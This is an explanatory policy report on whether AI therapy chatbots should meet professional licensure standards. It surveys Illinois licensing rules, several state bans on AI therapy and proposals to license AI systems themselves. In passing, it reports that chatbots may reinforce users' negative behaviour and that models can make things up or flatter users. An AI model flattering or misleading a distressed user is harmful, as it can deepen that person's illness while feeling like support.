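# Should AI Systems Acting as Therapists Meet Professional Licensure Standards?

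## What a therapist's licence requires and which AI systems are in question

In the United States, a person who treats depression, anxiety or other mental disorders for a living generally needs a state licence. The state grants it after training, supervised work and an examination, and can revoke it. Psychologists, counsellors and clinical social workers each have their own kind. Many people now also talk about their distress with AI chatbots, which have no licence, and state legislatures, courts and the federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) are working out what the law should require of these systems. The therapist's licence is the obvious model, but it combines several quite different requirements, and the AI systems include products as different as scripted wellness apps and role-play characters. How well the model fits therefore depends on the requirement and the system.

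### What it takes to get a licence

Each state writes its own licensing rules. Illinois is a convenient example, partly because in 2025 it became one of the first states to restrict AI therapy by statute. The Illinois General Assembly's *Clinical Psychologist Licensing Act* sets the standards for psychologists. The state's licensing department, the Illinois Department of Financial and Professional Regulation (IDFPR), publishes a guide for clinical counsellors, *Qualifications for Licensure* (2025), and another of the same title for clinical social workers.

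| Illinois licence | Degree | Supervised work | Examination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical psychologist (usual route) | Doctorate in psychology | Two years of at least 1,750 hours each, one an internship and one after the doctorate | An examination that the state authorises |
| Clinical professional counsellor | Master's or doctorate in counselling or a related field, at least 60 semester hours since July 2026 | 3,360 hours after the degree, at least half of them serving clients directly | Two national counselling examinations, or one for rehabilitation counsellors |
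| Clinical social worker | Accredited master's or doctorate in social work | 3,000 clinical hours after a master's, 2,000 after a doctorate | A national clinical examination, or a further 3,000 supervised hours |

A supervised psychology trainee works under the "order, control and full professional responsibility" of a licensed psychologist. The clients belong to the supervisor or the agency, and the trainee may not pay or employ the supervisor. Trainee counsellors and social workers must average at least four hours a month in supervision. For a counsellor who finishes in two years, that is about four hours in every 140, so much of the work is presumably unobserved.

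The examination requirement in Illinois is somewhat flexible. An applicant for a social work licence who has attempted the national test since January 2019 can substitute the extra 3,000 hours of supervised practice for a pass. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0301* will soon allow psychologists to take their examination on graduating, before the postdoctoral year. Illinois seems to regard long supervised practice as evidence of competence in its own right, so anyone who proposes to examine software instead of a person has to decide what would replace that practice.

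Other states require much the same. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Licensed Professional Clinical Counselor* requirements include 3,000 supervised hours over at least 104 weeks, an exam on state law and ethics, and one of the two national exams that Illinois uses.

After that, the requirements are light. IDFPR's *Section 1400.60 Continuing Education* requires psychologists to complete 24 hours of courses every two years, including at least three on ethics. Counsellors must complete 30 hours per renewal under IDFPR's *Section 1375.220 Continuing Education*. Both professions are exempt from these hours at the first renewal, and psychologists who keep renewing do not have to retake the licensing examination.

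### The parts of a licence

The dispute over AI therapists is as much about scope of practice, protected titles, duties of conduct, discipline and personal liability as about the entry standards that most people associate with licensing.

A scope of practice sets out which services a licence holder may provide. Illinois defines clinical psychology broadly, as the independent evaluation, diagnosis and treatment of mental, emotional and behavioural disorders by methods that include psychotherapy, hypnosis and behaviour modification. The definition does not include medicine, and a psychologist who wants to prescribe drugs needs a second licence with its own 14 months of clinical training. Each practitioner's personal scope is narrower, because IDFPR's *Section 1400.50 Unethical, Unauthorized, or Unprofessional Conduct* makes practising beyond one's competency a ground for suspension or revocation.

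States can regulate therapy by restricting a title or a practice. A title restriction forbids unlicensed people from "holding themselves out" as psychologists, which means calling themselves psychologists or implying that they are. A practice restriction forbids unlicensed people from doing the work, whatever they call it. If someone without a licence advertises as a "calm coach" and charges for weekly talks meant to cure panic attacks, a practice restriction might apply to them, but a title restriction would not.

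Illinois has both, with different penalties. The criminal offence is a misdemeanour the first time and a felony after that. It covers "clinical psychological services", which the act defines as services that the provider describes with words such as "psychological" or "psychologist". The civil penalty, up to $10,000 per offence, applies more broadly, to anyone who practises clinical psychology without a licence. The act still exempts many people. For example, clergy, self-help groups and the staff of non-profit organisations may offer emotional support without a licence, provided they do not present themselves as psychologists.

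In The Hastings Center's *The Limits of Unauthorized Practice in Regulating Mental Health AI*, Roee Amir, Vardit Ravitsky and Glenn Cohen describe the same division in medical licensing statutes. They expect the practice half to be much harder to apply to chatbots, because in mental health care the conversation is itself the treatment, and it can shift from chat to assessment with no clear line between the two.

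Licence holders also owe duties that a friend or coach does not. Illinois psychologists must keep clients' disclosures confidential, with listed exceptions such as the client's consent, some homicide trials and malpractice suits. They must also report suspected child abuse and tell the department about malpractice judgments and settlements against them. Many states add a duty to warn, which requires a therapist to act when a client makes a serious threat against an identifiable person.

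The Illinois General Assembly's *225 ILCS 15/15* currently lists 24 grounds for disciplining a psychologist, including gross negligence, fraud in the licence application and addiction that impairs judgment. The department can reprimand a psychologist, impose probation, suspend or revoke the licence, and impose fines of up to $10,000 per violation. Counsellors face the same range of sanctions under the Illinois General Assembly's *225 ILCS 107/80*. A psychologist normally gets 30 days' notice and a hearing, but if the evidence points to imminent danger to the public, the head of the department can suspend the licence at once and hold the hearing within 30 days. The psychology board, which has eight psychologists, two physicians and one member of the public, only advises the department, whereas in many other states the board makes the decision.

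A client who is harmed can also sue for malpractice. The client has to show that the therapist fell below the standard of care, meaning what a reasonably competent professional would have done in the circumstances, and that this failure caused the harm. Neither discipline nor a lawsuit is much of a substitute for the other, because discipline can end a career without compensating anyone, and a lawsuit can compensate the client without affecting the therapist's licence. Both assume that an identifiable person did the work. Illinois makes this a requirement by allowing a company to offer psychological services only if everyone who provides them holds a licence, except for trainees, whose supervisors answer for them.

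The Illinois psychologist act expires on 1 January 2027 unless lawmakers extend it. PolicyRisk reports that a bill moving the date to 2032 has passed.

### The systems in question

The products people use for support differ in how they generate replies and, more importantly for the law, in what their makers say they are for.

Scripted therapy apps came first. Their designers write the replies in advance and the software chooses among them, so a person has approved nearly everything a user sees. The best known is Woebot, launched in 2017 by the psychologist Alison Darcy's company, Woebot Health. Darcy reports in the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care* that more than 1.5 million people used it. The designers made Woebot look like a cartoon robot and gave it a robot's bad habits so that nobody would mistake it for a human. Its messages repeated that it was not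 a crisis service and that no person was reading along. The terms for Wysa, another app that grew out of this approach, state that it "does not provide medical advice or diagnoses".

Purpose-built generative chatbots are also meant for mental health, but they use a large language model to write each reply. A team at Dartmouth College built one called Therabot to treat people diagnosed with anxiety, depression or eating disorders, and trained it on example conversations the team had written. Therabot was still being tested in September 2025, according to an Associated Press report carried by Newsday, while the start-up Slingshot AI was already selling an AI therapy app called Ash.

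Earkick shows how easily a company can change whether its chatbot is presented as a therapist. The company at first avoided the word "therapist", then adopted it after users put it in their reviews, so that the app would turn up in searches. By September 2025 it had dropped therapeutic language again, and its website had changed from "Your empathetic AI counselor" to "chatbot for self care". A law that restricts titles would have treated Earkick differently at each stage, whereas applying a law that restricts practice would have required examining the chatbot's conversations.

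General-purpose chatbots include OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Their makers market them as assistants for almost any task, not as therapy. Most emotional support from AI probably comes from these systems because so many people already use them. According to a 2026 Pew Research Center survey reported by Good Morning America, 24% of Americans use chatbots daily.

Companion chatbots offer social or role-play conversation. On Character.AI, run by Character Technologies, users talk with personas. The company says it has "robust disclaimers" against relying on them for professional advice, but one persona was called "Licensed CBT Therapist" (CBT is cognitive behavioural therapy, a common structured treatment).

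Prescription software is at the other end of the range. Its maker claims that it treats a named illness, so the FDA regulates it as a medical device, and a clinician has to prescribe it. For example, in 2024 the FDA cleared Rejoyn, from Otsuka and Click Therapeutics, for adults with depression who also take an antidepressant. Rejoyn delivers exercises and short lessons and does not hold open-ended conversations. According to the American Academy report, wellness apps and general-purpose tools are often not classified as medical devices, even when people use them in ways that closely resemble clinical care.

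### How many people use AI for support, and why

In a national poll by KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, 16% of adults had sought mental health information from an AI chatbot in the past year, and 32% had sought health information of any kind. Among people aged 12 to 21, the share who had used chatbots for mental health advice reached 19.2% in 2025, up from 13.1%, according to a national study by McBain and colleagues cited in Awesome Capital's *More Youths Report Using AI Chatbots* (2026). Of those users, 63.3% had not discussed it with anyone.

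The American Counseling Association's *New Survey Reveals Professional Counselors Concerns About Consumers Use of AI* (2026) found that nearly 48% of consumers had used AI in place of a professional counsellor, three times KFF's share even though its question was more demanding. The gap suggests a narrower sample, perhaps of people who already used AI or had already looked for counselling, so KFF's number is the safer guide to adults in general. However, looking for information falls short of receiving therapy, and polls cannot measure how many of these conversations would count as practising psychology under a statute like Illinois's.

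The American Psychological Association surveyed 1,242 licensed psychologists in April 2026, according to Health Populi's *Most Psychologists Say Their Patients Use AI for Mental Health Support* (2026). Of these, 77% reported that patients were using AI, according to Scientific American's *1 in 3 psychologists say their patients use AI*. Some 39% had talked with patients who used it to diagnose themselves, about a third had patients who treated it as an additional mental health professional, and 97% thought that chatbots could inadvertently reinforce negative behaviour. These are shares of psychologists, so a psychologist with one such patient counts the same as one with thirty. The survey also misses people who talk to a chatbot but see no therapist, the group that licensing rules would affect most.

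Human therapists are scarce in much of the country. In August 2024, the federal Health Resources and Services Administration counted about 122 million people living in areas it had designated as short of mental health professionals. Vaile Wright, who oversees health care innovation at the American Psychological Association, told the Associated Press that high costs and uneven access for insured patients add to the problem.

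Much of the demand for chatbots would probably remain even if every county had enough therapists. In a KFF poll, about one in five people who use AI for health said cost or access was a major reason, with larger shares among young and lower-income people, while most said they wanted quick and immediate advice. A Gallup study reported by PBS likewise found that only a small share turned to AI because care was too expensive or inconvenient. These questions covered health in general, though, and the shortage of therapists may well matter more in mental health.

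### Four answers

Some people would allow only licensed human professionals to provide therapy, with AI at most assisting them. Others would license the AI system itself, after testing its knowledge, safety behaviour and clinical performance much as trainee clinicians are tested. A third group would regulate therapy software as a medical device, requiring a company to show the FDA that its product is safe and effective before selling it. In the American Psychiatric Association's 2026 member survey, 77% of respondents favoured FDA clearance for such apps. Supporters of disclosure and liability would let people use systems that have no licence or prior approval, provided that makers state plainly what the systems are and are legally liable for the harm they cause.

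## The case for reserving therapy to licensed people

Five US states have made it unlawful for a company to offer AI therapy to the public unless a human professional provides it. Colorado has a narrower law that limits what therapists may delegate to AI. All six laws date from 2025 or 2026, but the argument behind them is older than chatbots. On this view, therapy requires a trained person whom the state can punish for doing it badly, because a client in distress cannot judge the quality of the work.

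### The argument from training and accountability

Representative Amy Kuhn, who sponsored Maine's law, told a legislative committee that making therapeutic decisions, interacting with clients and recommending treatment depend on a professional's "training, experience, judgment, and ethical decision making", the Sun Journal reported. States require long supervised practice, which gives her claim some support. Mario Treto, who heads IDFPR, the Illinois licensing department, contrasted qualified professionals with "computer programs that pull information from all corners of the internet", according to Open Minds' *Illinois Enacts Law Prohibiting AI Therapy*.

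Accountability is probably the more durable half of the case, because it holds however good the models become. When a psychologist harms a client, the state can question, fine or suspend them. A chatbot has no licence to suspend, even if it helps more people than the average therapist. In a statement from Colorado House Democrats, Representative Mabrey, a sponsor of Colorado's law, called chatbots "biased, unlicensed tools" and opposed using them for therapy without oversight. The company behind a chatbot often has far more money to lose than any therapist, but a fine would not stop it from offering therapy the way suspending a licence stops a therapist from practising.

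Clients may find bad therapy harder to recognise than bad plumbing, because someone with depression can enjoy a warm, agreeable conversation that does nothing for the depression or makes it worse. If a chatbot reinforces negative behaviour, as the psychologists in the American Psychological Association's survey feared, the client would probably experience that as support. Many young users tell nobody about these conversations, so other people often have no chance to notice the problem either. Low prices add to the worry. Senator Amabile, another Colorado sponsor, described some AI models as "bad actors claiming to offer low-cost care" in Colorado Senate Democrats' *Legislation to Establish Guardrails for AI in Healthcare Passes Committee*.

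Professionals also have their own interest in reserving therapy to licensed people. National Law Review's *Illinois Bans AI Therapy, Preserves Human Oversight in Care* (2025) quotes the Illinois law's aims, which include "protecting the jobs of Illinois' thousands of qualified behavioral health providers". In Maine, the organisation Spurwink helped draft the bill and then defended it in a Sun Journal opinion piece, arguing that licensing exists to keep unqualified people out of certain trades. This interest doesn't make the argument wrong, but it is a reason to check whether each clause protects clients or only providers.

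### The Illinois act, clause by clause

The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* became law on 1 August 2025 and took effect immediately. Its central clause bars any "individual, corporation, or entity" from providing, advertising or otherwise offering therapy to the public in Illinois, including through internet-based AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. The Act defines therapy as services "provided to diagnose, treat, or improve" a person's mental or behavioural health. Taken alone, "improve" would cover a meditation class, so much of the Act's scope depends on its exemptions.

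The act's licensed professionals include clinical psychologists, social workers, certified drug counsellors, music therapists and anyone else the state authorises to provide therapy, "except for a physician". Lawmakers probably meant to exempt doctors from the act's limits on AI. But the act allows only a "licensed professional" to offer therapy, so a literal reading would bar psychiatrists from doing so, which lawmakers almost certainly did not intend.

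Licensed clinicians may use AI for two kinds of work. "Administrative support" covers scheduling, billing and messages about logistics that contain no therapeutic advice. "Supplementary support" includes keeping records and therapy notes, finding referrals, and analysing anonymised data for signs of progress. In both cases the clinician keeps "full responsibility for all interactions, outputs, and data use".

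A clinician may not let AI make independent therapeutic decisions, communicate therapeutically with clients, or detect emotions or mental states. AI may produce treatment plans only if the clinician reviews and approves them. The ban on detecting emotions has no similar exception, so a tool that scans session transcripts for signs of suicidal thinking would seem to break it, even if a psychologist checked every alert. Such scanning is arguably one of the more useful things software could do for a therapist.

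The act defines "therapeutic communication" as any interaction in a clinical or professional setting that is intended to diagnose, treat or address someone's mental, emotional or behavioural concerns. Examples include reflecting a client's feelings, suggesting therapeutic strategies, and offering "emotional support, reassurance, or empathy" to a person in distress. A psychologist therefore cannot set up a chatbot to send an anxious client reassuring messages between sessions. It is less clear whether an app on someone's phone counts as a professional setting. This matters less for the ban on companies, which depends on the definition of therapy, because that definition does not mention a setting.

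The consent rule applies only when a clinician uses AI for supplementary support and records or transcribes the session. The clinician must then tell the client in writing that AI is involved and for what purpose, and must get a specific written agreement that the client can revoke. Accepting general terms of use or closing a pop-up does not count as agreement. A therapist who types notes from memory and has AI tidy them up does not need consent under this clause.

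The act exempts religious counselling that is explicitly faith-based and not presented as clinical. It also exempts peer support, meaning encouragement and guidance, without clinical intervention, from "individuals with lived experience" of mental illness or recovery.Utility self-help materials and educational resources are exempt if they are open to the public and do not claim to offer therapy. A man who has recovered from addiction may therefore spend every evening talking strangers through their cravings without any training, while a chatbot cannot qualify as a peer because it has no lived experience. This is in tension with the argument from training. A defender of the act could answer that people who go to a priest or a peer group know they are not getting treatment, and the act's purpose clause presents the exemptions as a matter of individual choice and access to community support.

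IDFPR may investigate suspected violations and, after a hearing, impose a civil penalty of up to $10,000 per violation, depending on the harm and the circumstances. The act does not define what counts as a single violation. For an app with 50,000 Illinois users, the maximum would be $10,000, a trivial sum for any funded company, if the app counts as one violation, or $500 million if each user counts separately. The act gives clients no new right to sue.

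### How five other states differ

The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) uses a different test from Illinois's. It bars AI that is "specifically programmed" to provide what would count as professional mental health care if a person provided it. It also bars public schools from using AI to do the mental health work of school counsellors, psychologists and social workers.

The Rhode Island General Assembly's *Oversight of Artificial Intelligence Technology in Mental Health Care Act* (2026) borrows much of Illinois's wording, and Nixon Peabody's *Rhode Island joins the wave of states regulating AI in healthcare* (2026) dates it to 22 June. The Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to regulating the use of artificial intelligence* (2026) applies its ban to companies and treats a breach as a consumer protection violation. Maine likewise relies on its unfair trade practices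 law, according to the law firm Orrick. That law carries a civil penalty of up to $1,000 per violation, according to another firm, Verrill (2025), which was describing an earlier Maine statute on AI. The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1195* (2026) sets out that state's terms, and Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *HB 26-1195* (2026), a note on the law's costs, lists the penalties.

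| State | What the law bans | In force | Maximum penalty | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nevada | AI specifically programmed to provide mental health care, and claims that AI can provide it | 1 July 2025 | $15,000 per violation; discipline for clinicians | State health division; licensing boards |
| Rhode Island | Offering therapy, including by AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it | 22 June 2026 | None stated for AI therapy, only for breaches of confidentiality | Executive Office of Health and Human Services, which may investigate |
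| Vermont | Companies offering mental health services, including by AI, unless a mental health professional provides them | 17 June 2026 | Remedies under the Consumer Protection Act; discipline for clinicians | Attorney General; private lawsuits; licensing authorities |
| Maine | Advertising or offering therapy through internet-based AI unless a licensed professional provides it | 29 July 2026 | $1,000 per violation, on Verrill's figure; discipline for clinicians | Attorney General; private lawsuits; licensing boards |
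| Colorado | Clinicians letting AI conduct therapy without them, and claims that AI provides psychotherapy | 12 August 2026 | $5,000 per violation for clinicians; $20,000 for deceptive claims | Licensing boards; Attorney General; district attorneys |

Published lists of "bans" do not match these texts. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) counts Illinois, the five states in the table and Tennessee, but Tennessee's law restricts how a company presents its AI. Colorado does not belong on a list of bans either. The version introduced in February, the Colorado General Assembly's *HB26-1195* (2026), would have barred companies from offering psychotherapy unless a regulated professional provided it. The signed act has no such clause, although the July cost note still describes one.

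Sponsors of Colorado's law have also described it as broader than it is. During the debate, Senator Kyle Mullica said that in Colorado "a chatbot or artificial intelligence isn't providing that therapy", as News From The States reported. The act binds clinicians and bars companies from claiming that their AI provides psychotherapy or is equivalent to a therapist. A company that makes no such claim can offer therapy-like conversations without violating this act.

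Summaries also differ on when the laws take effect. Becker's Behavioral Health's *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* gives January 2027 for Rhode Island's law, which is the date for a separate act on AI companions that the governor signed the same month. For Maine's law, Orrick gives 14 July, but Becker's gives 29 July, the same date the Maine Hospital Association gives for all of that session's non-emergency laws.

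Unlike the other states in the group, Vermont does not strictly reserve therapy to licensed people. Its definition of a mental health professional includes peer support providers and "nonlicensed or noncertified" psychotherapists on the state's roster. The law evidently gives more weight to whether a human provides the service than to whether that person has passed an examination. This fits the argument from accountability better than the argument from training, since the state can discipline someone on its roster.

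### California's bill and its veto

California came close to joining them with Senator Steve Padilla's SB 903, which would have reserved therapy for licensed professionals and limited their use of AI to administrative and supplementary tasks. Padilla's office quoted him as saying that AI could be a tool for professionals, "but it cannot be the professional itself".

In April, the California Senate Committee on Business, Professions and Economic Development's *SB 903* (2026) described a ban on offering psychotherapy, including through any kind of AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. The licensing boards could take legal action. By the end of August, Becker's Behavioral Health's *California AI therapy bot ban heads to governor's desk* described a ban on therapy that a "companion chatbot" provides, which sounds narrower. The bill also had rules on recording sessions much like Illinois's.

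The California Assembly passed SB 903 by 74 votes to 1 on 30 August 2026, and the Senate agreed to the final text by 40 to 0 the next day, according to LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 30 September. Both votes were far above the two-thirds needed to override a veto, but LegiScan's last entry lists consideration of the veto as pending.

California law already forbids anyone to practise psychology or professional clinical counselling without a licence, as a California State Assembly committee paper sets out, and the veto of SB 903 left that ban in place. The bill would have removed the need to argue about whether a chatbot's conversations amount to practising. It would also have specified which uses of AI were safe for clinicians, though that part had little to do with chatbots sold to the public.

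### One chatbot in three states

Suppose a company charges $20 a month for a chatbot it advertises as "therapy for anxiety". The chatbot asks about symptoms, teaches exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy and adjusts them each week, with no clinician involved.

In Illinois, the company faces a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation because it is offering a service to treat a mental health problem and no licensed professional conducts it. Nevada could penalise the company up to $15,000 for an advertisement indicating that the AI can provide mental health care, and up to another $15,000 for programming the chatbot to do what a therapist does.

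Suppose the company deletes the word "therapy" and sells the same software as "self-help for worriers". This would help it in Illinois, where the act exempts self-help materials that do not purport to offer therapy, though a regulator could object that a program which questions users and sets them weekly tasks is more than "materials". Nevada exempts advertisements and statements about self-help products, but the exemption does not mention the state's separate bar on "specifically programmed" systems. The new label would therefore help against a claim about advertising, but the company could still be liable for the software itself.

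Pennsylvania has no AI therapy law. If a chatbot is presented as software, the state would have to show that the chatbot practises a licensed profession, under statutes written for people. If it is presented as a clinician, the state's case is easier to make. *U.S. states are all over the map* (Lopopolo, 2026) reports that Pennsylvania sued Character.AI in May 2026 for the unlicensed practice of medicine over a persona that claimed to be a psychiatrist. The same software, with the same effect on an anxious user, could therefore be unlawful in Nevada, arguable in Illinois and probably tolerated in Pennsylvania.

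### Chatbots that claim to be nothing in particular

These laws may barely affect general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT. Nevada's "specifically programmed" test seems to exclude them, though Illinois's wording is more open to interpretation. OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT as a mental health service, but when ChatGPT takes someone through breathing exercises during a panic attack, a regulator could say that it is providing a service to improve that person's mental health. But the same reading would cover a search engine that returned the exercises, so a court might well look at what the company offers as a whole instead.

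Maine's law is narrower than the publicity for the bill suggested. Maine House Democrats' *Kuhn presents measure to clarify how AI can be used* said the measure would ensure that chatbots "such as ChatGPT" could not replace live therapists. According to Orrick's summary, the enacted law applies to advertising or offering therapy services through AI. A person in Maine who uses ChatGPT instead of seeing a therapist breaks no law, and OpenAI probably does not either.

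This creates a bad incentive. The ban clearly applies to a company that designs a chatbot for depression, tests it on depressed people and tells the public what it is for. But if millions of depressed people use a company's general assistant, which it has never tested for that purpose, the company has a decent argument that the ban does not apply. In Nevada, carefully training an assistant to help distressed users might even increase its maker's risk of liability.

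Supporters can fairly respond that licensing has always stopped people from setting up as unlicensed doctors without stopping anyone from asking a well-read friend about a rash. That comparison is weaker when the friend is an AI system talking to millions of people at once. Supporters who make it also concede that the laws protect people mainly from products sold as therapy, which is a narrower aim than ensuring that people in distress get qualified help.

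### Enforcement

The actions against chatbot companies that Lopopolo described in July 2026 came from states with no AI therapy law. Pennsylvania had filed a lawsuit, and Texas's attorney general had been investigating Meta AI Studio and Character.AI since August 2025 over claims that they marketed themselves as mental health tools. Both states relied on older statutes, and Lopopolo concluded that this looked like the fastest way to hold companies to account. If so, the new bans matter most for chatbots that are presented accurately, because the older laws already cover misrepresentation.

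Colorado's Legislative Council Staff assumed that clinicians would comply, that few new cases would reach the courts, and that agencies would need no extra money or staff. The attorney general's office will handle complaints about AI alongside its other consumer complaints. Budget estimates tend to be conservative about new work, but these suggest that nobody plans to look for violations.

A more basic problem with Rhode Island's law is that it lets the state's health office investigate any violation but provides penalties only for breaches of confidentiality. Orrick's tracker suggests that an injunction or the loss of a licence is probably available. An app company has no licence to lose, so for the businesses that the ban mainly targets, the realistic threat would be an injunction.

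### Clinicians who want to supervise a tool

Suppose a psychologist wants a client to practise with a well-tested AI program between sessions and plans to read the transcripts each morning. This is close to how clinicians already use workbooks, and it keeps a trained person in charge who can be punished. The strictest laws still forbid it. Illinois prohibits the program from communicating therapeutically with a client, even if the psychologist reviews every transcript. Nevada bars clinicians from using AI in connection with direct care for anything beyond administrative support.

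The National Association of Social Workers' Nevada chapter reads that state's law more generously. Its *AI regulation in Nevada* advises members that licensed humans must perform therapy, assessment and diagnosis themselves but may use AI tools to assist with these tasks. That advice is hard to reconcile with the statute, whose examples of permitted use are scheduling, records, billing, data analysis for operational purposes, and managing session notes. Clinicians who go further risk discipline, even if they are following the chapter's advice.

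Colorado's act allows AI to talk with a client only while the clinician takes part in real time, and it specifies that reviewing the conversation afterwards does not count. The act exempts wellness tools and FDA-authorised products, but only if the product "does not diagnose or treat mental health disorders". An AI program that the FDA had cleared to treat depression would therefore not qualify. It seems backwards to exempt the tools with the weakest claims and exclude those with the best evidence.

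Rhode Island and Vermont are more permissive. In Rhode Island, AI may communicate directly with a client within an established treatment relationship if the client consents. The clinician is responsible for clinical judgement and reasonable oversight, but not for the vendor's design or outputs. Vermont lets professionals use AI tools that comply with federal privacy law, including FDA-authorised products they prescribe or recommend, as long as the professionals review and approve the services. Rhode Island goes further and exempts FDA-cleared AI tools from its act entirely.

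The Reason Foundation's *Nevada's ban on AI therapists highlights regulation based on fear* argues that Nevada's approach could deny residents a treatment that is safe and effective before anyone has had the chance to show that it is. How state laws treat research partly supports this argument. Vermont, Maine, Rhode Island and Colorado allow approved studies, but the 2025 laws in Illinois and Nevada contain no exception for research. If a state bans a treatment for lack of evidence and also makes it legally risky to collect that evidence, it has no obvious way to find out that the ban was a mistake.

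The sponsors answer that clinicians lose very little. Representative Gretchen Rydin said that Colorado's law "does not hamper licensed professionals' use of AI for administrative purposes", according to Digital Health Insights. This is true, but the critics were not objecting to limits on administrative use. A better reply would be that legislators can change the limits once there is evidence to justify it. Vermont's act takes a first step by requiring the state's AI advisory council to report by 15 January 2027 on how mental health professionals should be allowed to use AI, with recommendations for new legislation.

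## The case for licensing the AI system itself

Some doctors and health policy researchers propose licensing AI systems themselves. They argue that a system that questions patients, interprets their answers and advises on treatment is doing a practitioner's job, so regulators should examine, supervise and discipline it much as they do practitioners. A licence would also give the state something to suspend, which supporters of human-only therapy point out that chatbots lack. These proposals cover medicine in general, and applying them to therapy is harder than it seems.

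### From examination to discipline

In *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (2025), Bressman, Shachar, Stern and colleagues argue that licensing would suit generative AI better than the FDA's rules for medical software. Those rules work best for a tool with one manufacturer and one narrow task, such as classifying lung lesions. A large language model can do many clinical tasks, and one company may build it, another fine-tune it and a third add plug-ins. Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, sets out the steps of the proposal:

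1. The system takes "AI national board examinations", which test it on a predefined list of competencies.
2. It then works under supervision in accredited health systems, as a kind of AI "residency".
3. The licence specifies which functions the system may perform, for which patients, and how closely a clinician must oversee each one.
4. Each hospital decides which of those functions to allow on its own premises, monitors the results and can switch the system off.
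5. Every year the system retakes updated tests, and the licensing board reviews its clinical results.
6. The board handles complaints. It can put a system on probation, require a patch, or suspend or revoke the licence, and it keeps a public database of disciplined systems.

The supervising clinician and the institution are liable when the AI system's licence is restricted or its function is high-risk. Liability shifts to the developer as the system works more independently, for example on lower-risk functions. This should discourage developers from seeking more autonomy for a system than it can handle.

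The authors would prefer a new federal board to run the licensing system, but they also suggest an alternative that uses existing bodies. The FDA would assess AI systems before release, so developers wouldn't have to apply in all 50 states, and state medical boards would handle discipline.

### Systems that work without a clinician

Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel (2026), in *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI*, apply licensing to systems that make decisions about care without a clinician reviewing each case. They start from the shortage of doctors. Alon Bergman told Penn LDI that using AI to make existing clinicians more productive cannot close a gap of tens of thousands of physicians, and that having clinicians see more patients can worsen burnout. On this view, only systems that handle a defined part of care largely on their own add real capacity.

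They also propose requiring a system that offers primary care to match or beat the median recent human candidate on all three steps of the US Medical Licensing Examination, and on any relevant specialty exams. The system would then see a set number of patients in a clinic while human clinicians reviewed its cases. The resulting licence would cover a limited scope in that setting and need renewal every year or two. Congress would create an Office of Clinical AI Oversight, funded by developers' fees, whose certification would bind the states. States would still set rules on scope of practice, supervision and enforcement.

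*AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (Bressman, 2026) argues that passing a board-style exam is no longer a meaningful benchmark, because models can excel at test questions and still make things up, flatter users or behave unpredictably in practice. This seems right, and it matters even more for therapy, where a written exam tests little of the skill.

Ezekiel Emanuel expects that keeping a human in the loop could make results worse as models become more accurate (Southwick, 2026, *Ezekiel Emanuel*). That is plausible for diagnosis, where there is often a right answer that a human could overrule. It is less obvious for therapy, where much of a reviewer's job would be to notice when a series of pleasant conversations was not helping the patient.

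### The bills

The Healthy Technology Act of 2025, a bill in Congress, would let AI systems prescribe drugs without human sign-off if a state approves. Bressman noted that it was still in committee as of April 2026. The bill would not apply to chatbots that only talk with users.

The state-level proposals go further. The Cicero Institute, a policy group, drafted a model bill that would create a new type of health care provider, a company licensed to operate clinical AI. The first version, *The AI Medical Services Act*, was stricter in several respects than the second, *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026). The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which circulates model bills among state legislators, has posted its own draft, the *Clinical AI Services Act*, for its members to debate. ALEC's draft closely follows the second Cicero version.

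| | Cicero's first version | ALEC's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who grants licences | An independent board of 11, including a psychologist | A state official, advised by a board of nine with no seat reserved for a psychologist |
| Provisional licence | Up to two years | At least two years, unless the official approves a full licence sooner |
| Records of each software version | The whole system, including the model's weights | Excludes outside models that the company cannot access |
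| Sales pressure | Bans paid advertising, and prompts that nudge patients to buy things | Bans paid advertising |

Both versions include a licence, "Class C", that would suit a therapy chatbot. It covers therapy, coaching and monitoring that involve no diagnosis. The system can work from a diagnosis, a referral or a condition that patients identify themselves. Someone whose exhaustion is caused by an underactive thyroid could therefore decide that it is depression and start treatment without anyone checking.

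Many therapy chatbots might not need the licence. The drafts exempt "advisory" AI for chronic and non-critical conditions, including AI that gives therapeutic suggestions directly to patients and leaves them to decide what to do, as much ordinary therapy does. A chatbot advising someone in a suicidal crisis would probably count as handling a critical condition, which normally requires a licence. But the drafts also exempt systems that take no clinical action themselves and that nobody could reasonably rely on as a substitute for professional judgement. Companies would presumably write their disclaimers to qualify for this exemption.

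The drafts are also generous to licensees. In ALEC's version, any rule that materially restricts what licensed systems may do needs six of the advisory board's nine votes, so the four members chosen for expertise in fields such as health technology could block it. If the official misses the decision deadline, usually 90 days, the company gets a temporary licence by swearing that it meets the requirements. During the provisional period the state can cap patient numbers, but the cap does not apply to consenting patients who live in a designated shortage area and have a doctor's referral.

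Another clause limits non-economic damages during that period, except in cases of gross negligence or worse. The limit would matter more in therapy than in most of medicine, because bad therapy often causes distress but few medical bills or lost wages to claim for.

The Cicero Institute defends its approach by arguing that people will use AI for health care anyway, so legislators can only choose whether that happens inside or outside a regulated system. This is a strong argument for some kind of licence, but a weaker one for the institute's proposal because it would leave so many chatbots outside that system.

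### Utah's prescription pilot

The closest working example to licensing an AI system is in Utah, where the company Doctronic uses AI to renew prescriptions. Utah has not licensed the system. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), the state's licensing division instead promises not to take certain enforcement actions for 12 months. Either the office or the company can end the arrangement at any time, and injured patients can still sue.

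A patient proves their identity, photographs the pill bottle and answers questions about symptoms, side effects and other drugs. The system then either recommends a renewal or passes the case to a doctor. It may not start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew controlled substances. The permitted drugs include common antidepressants such as sertraline and fluoxetine.

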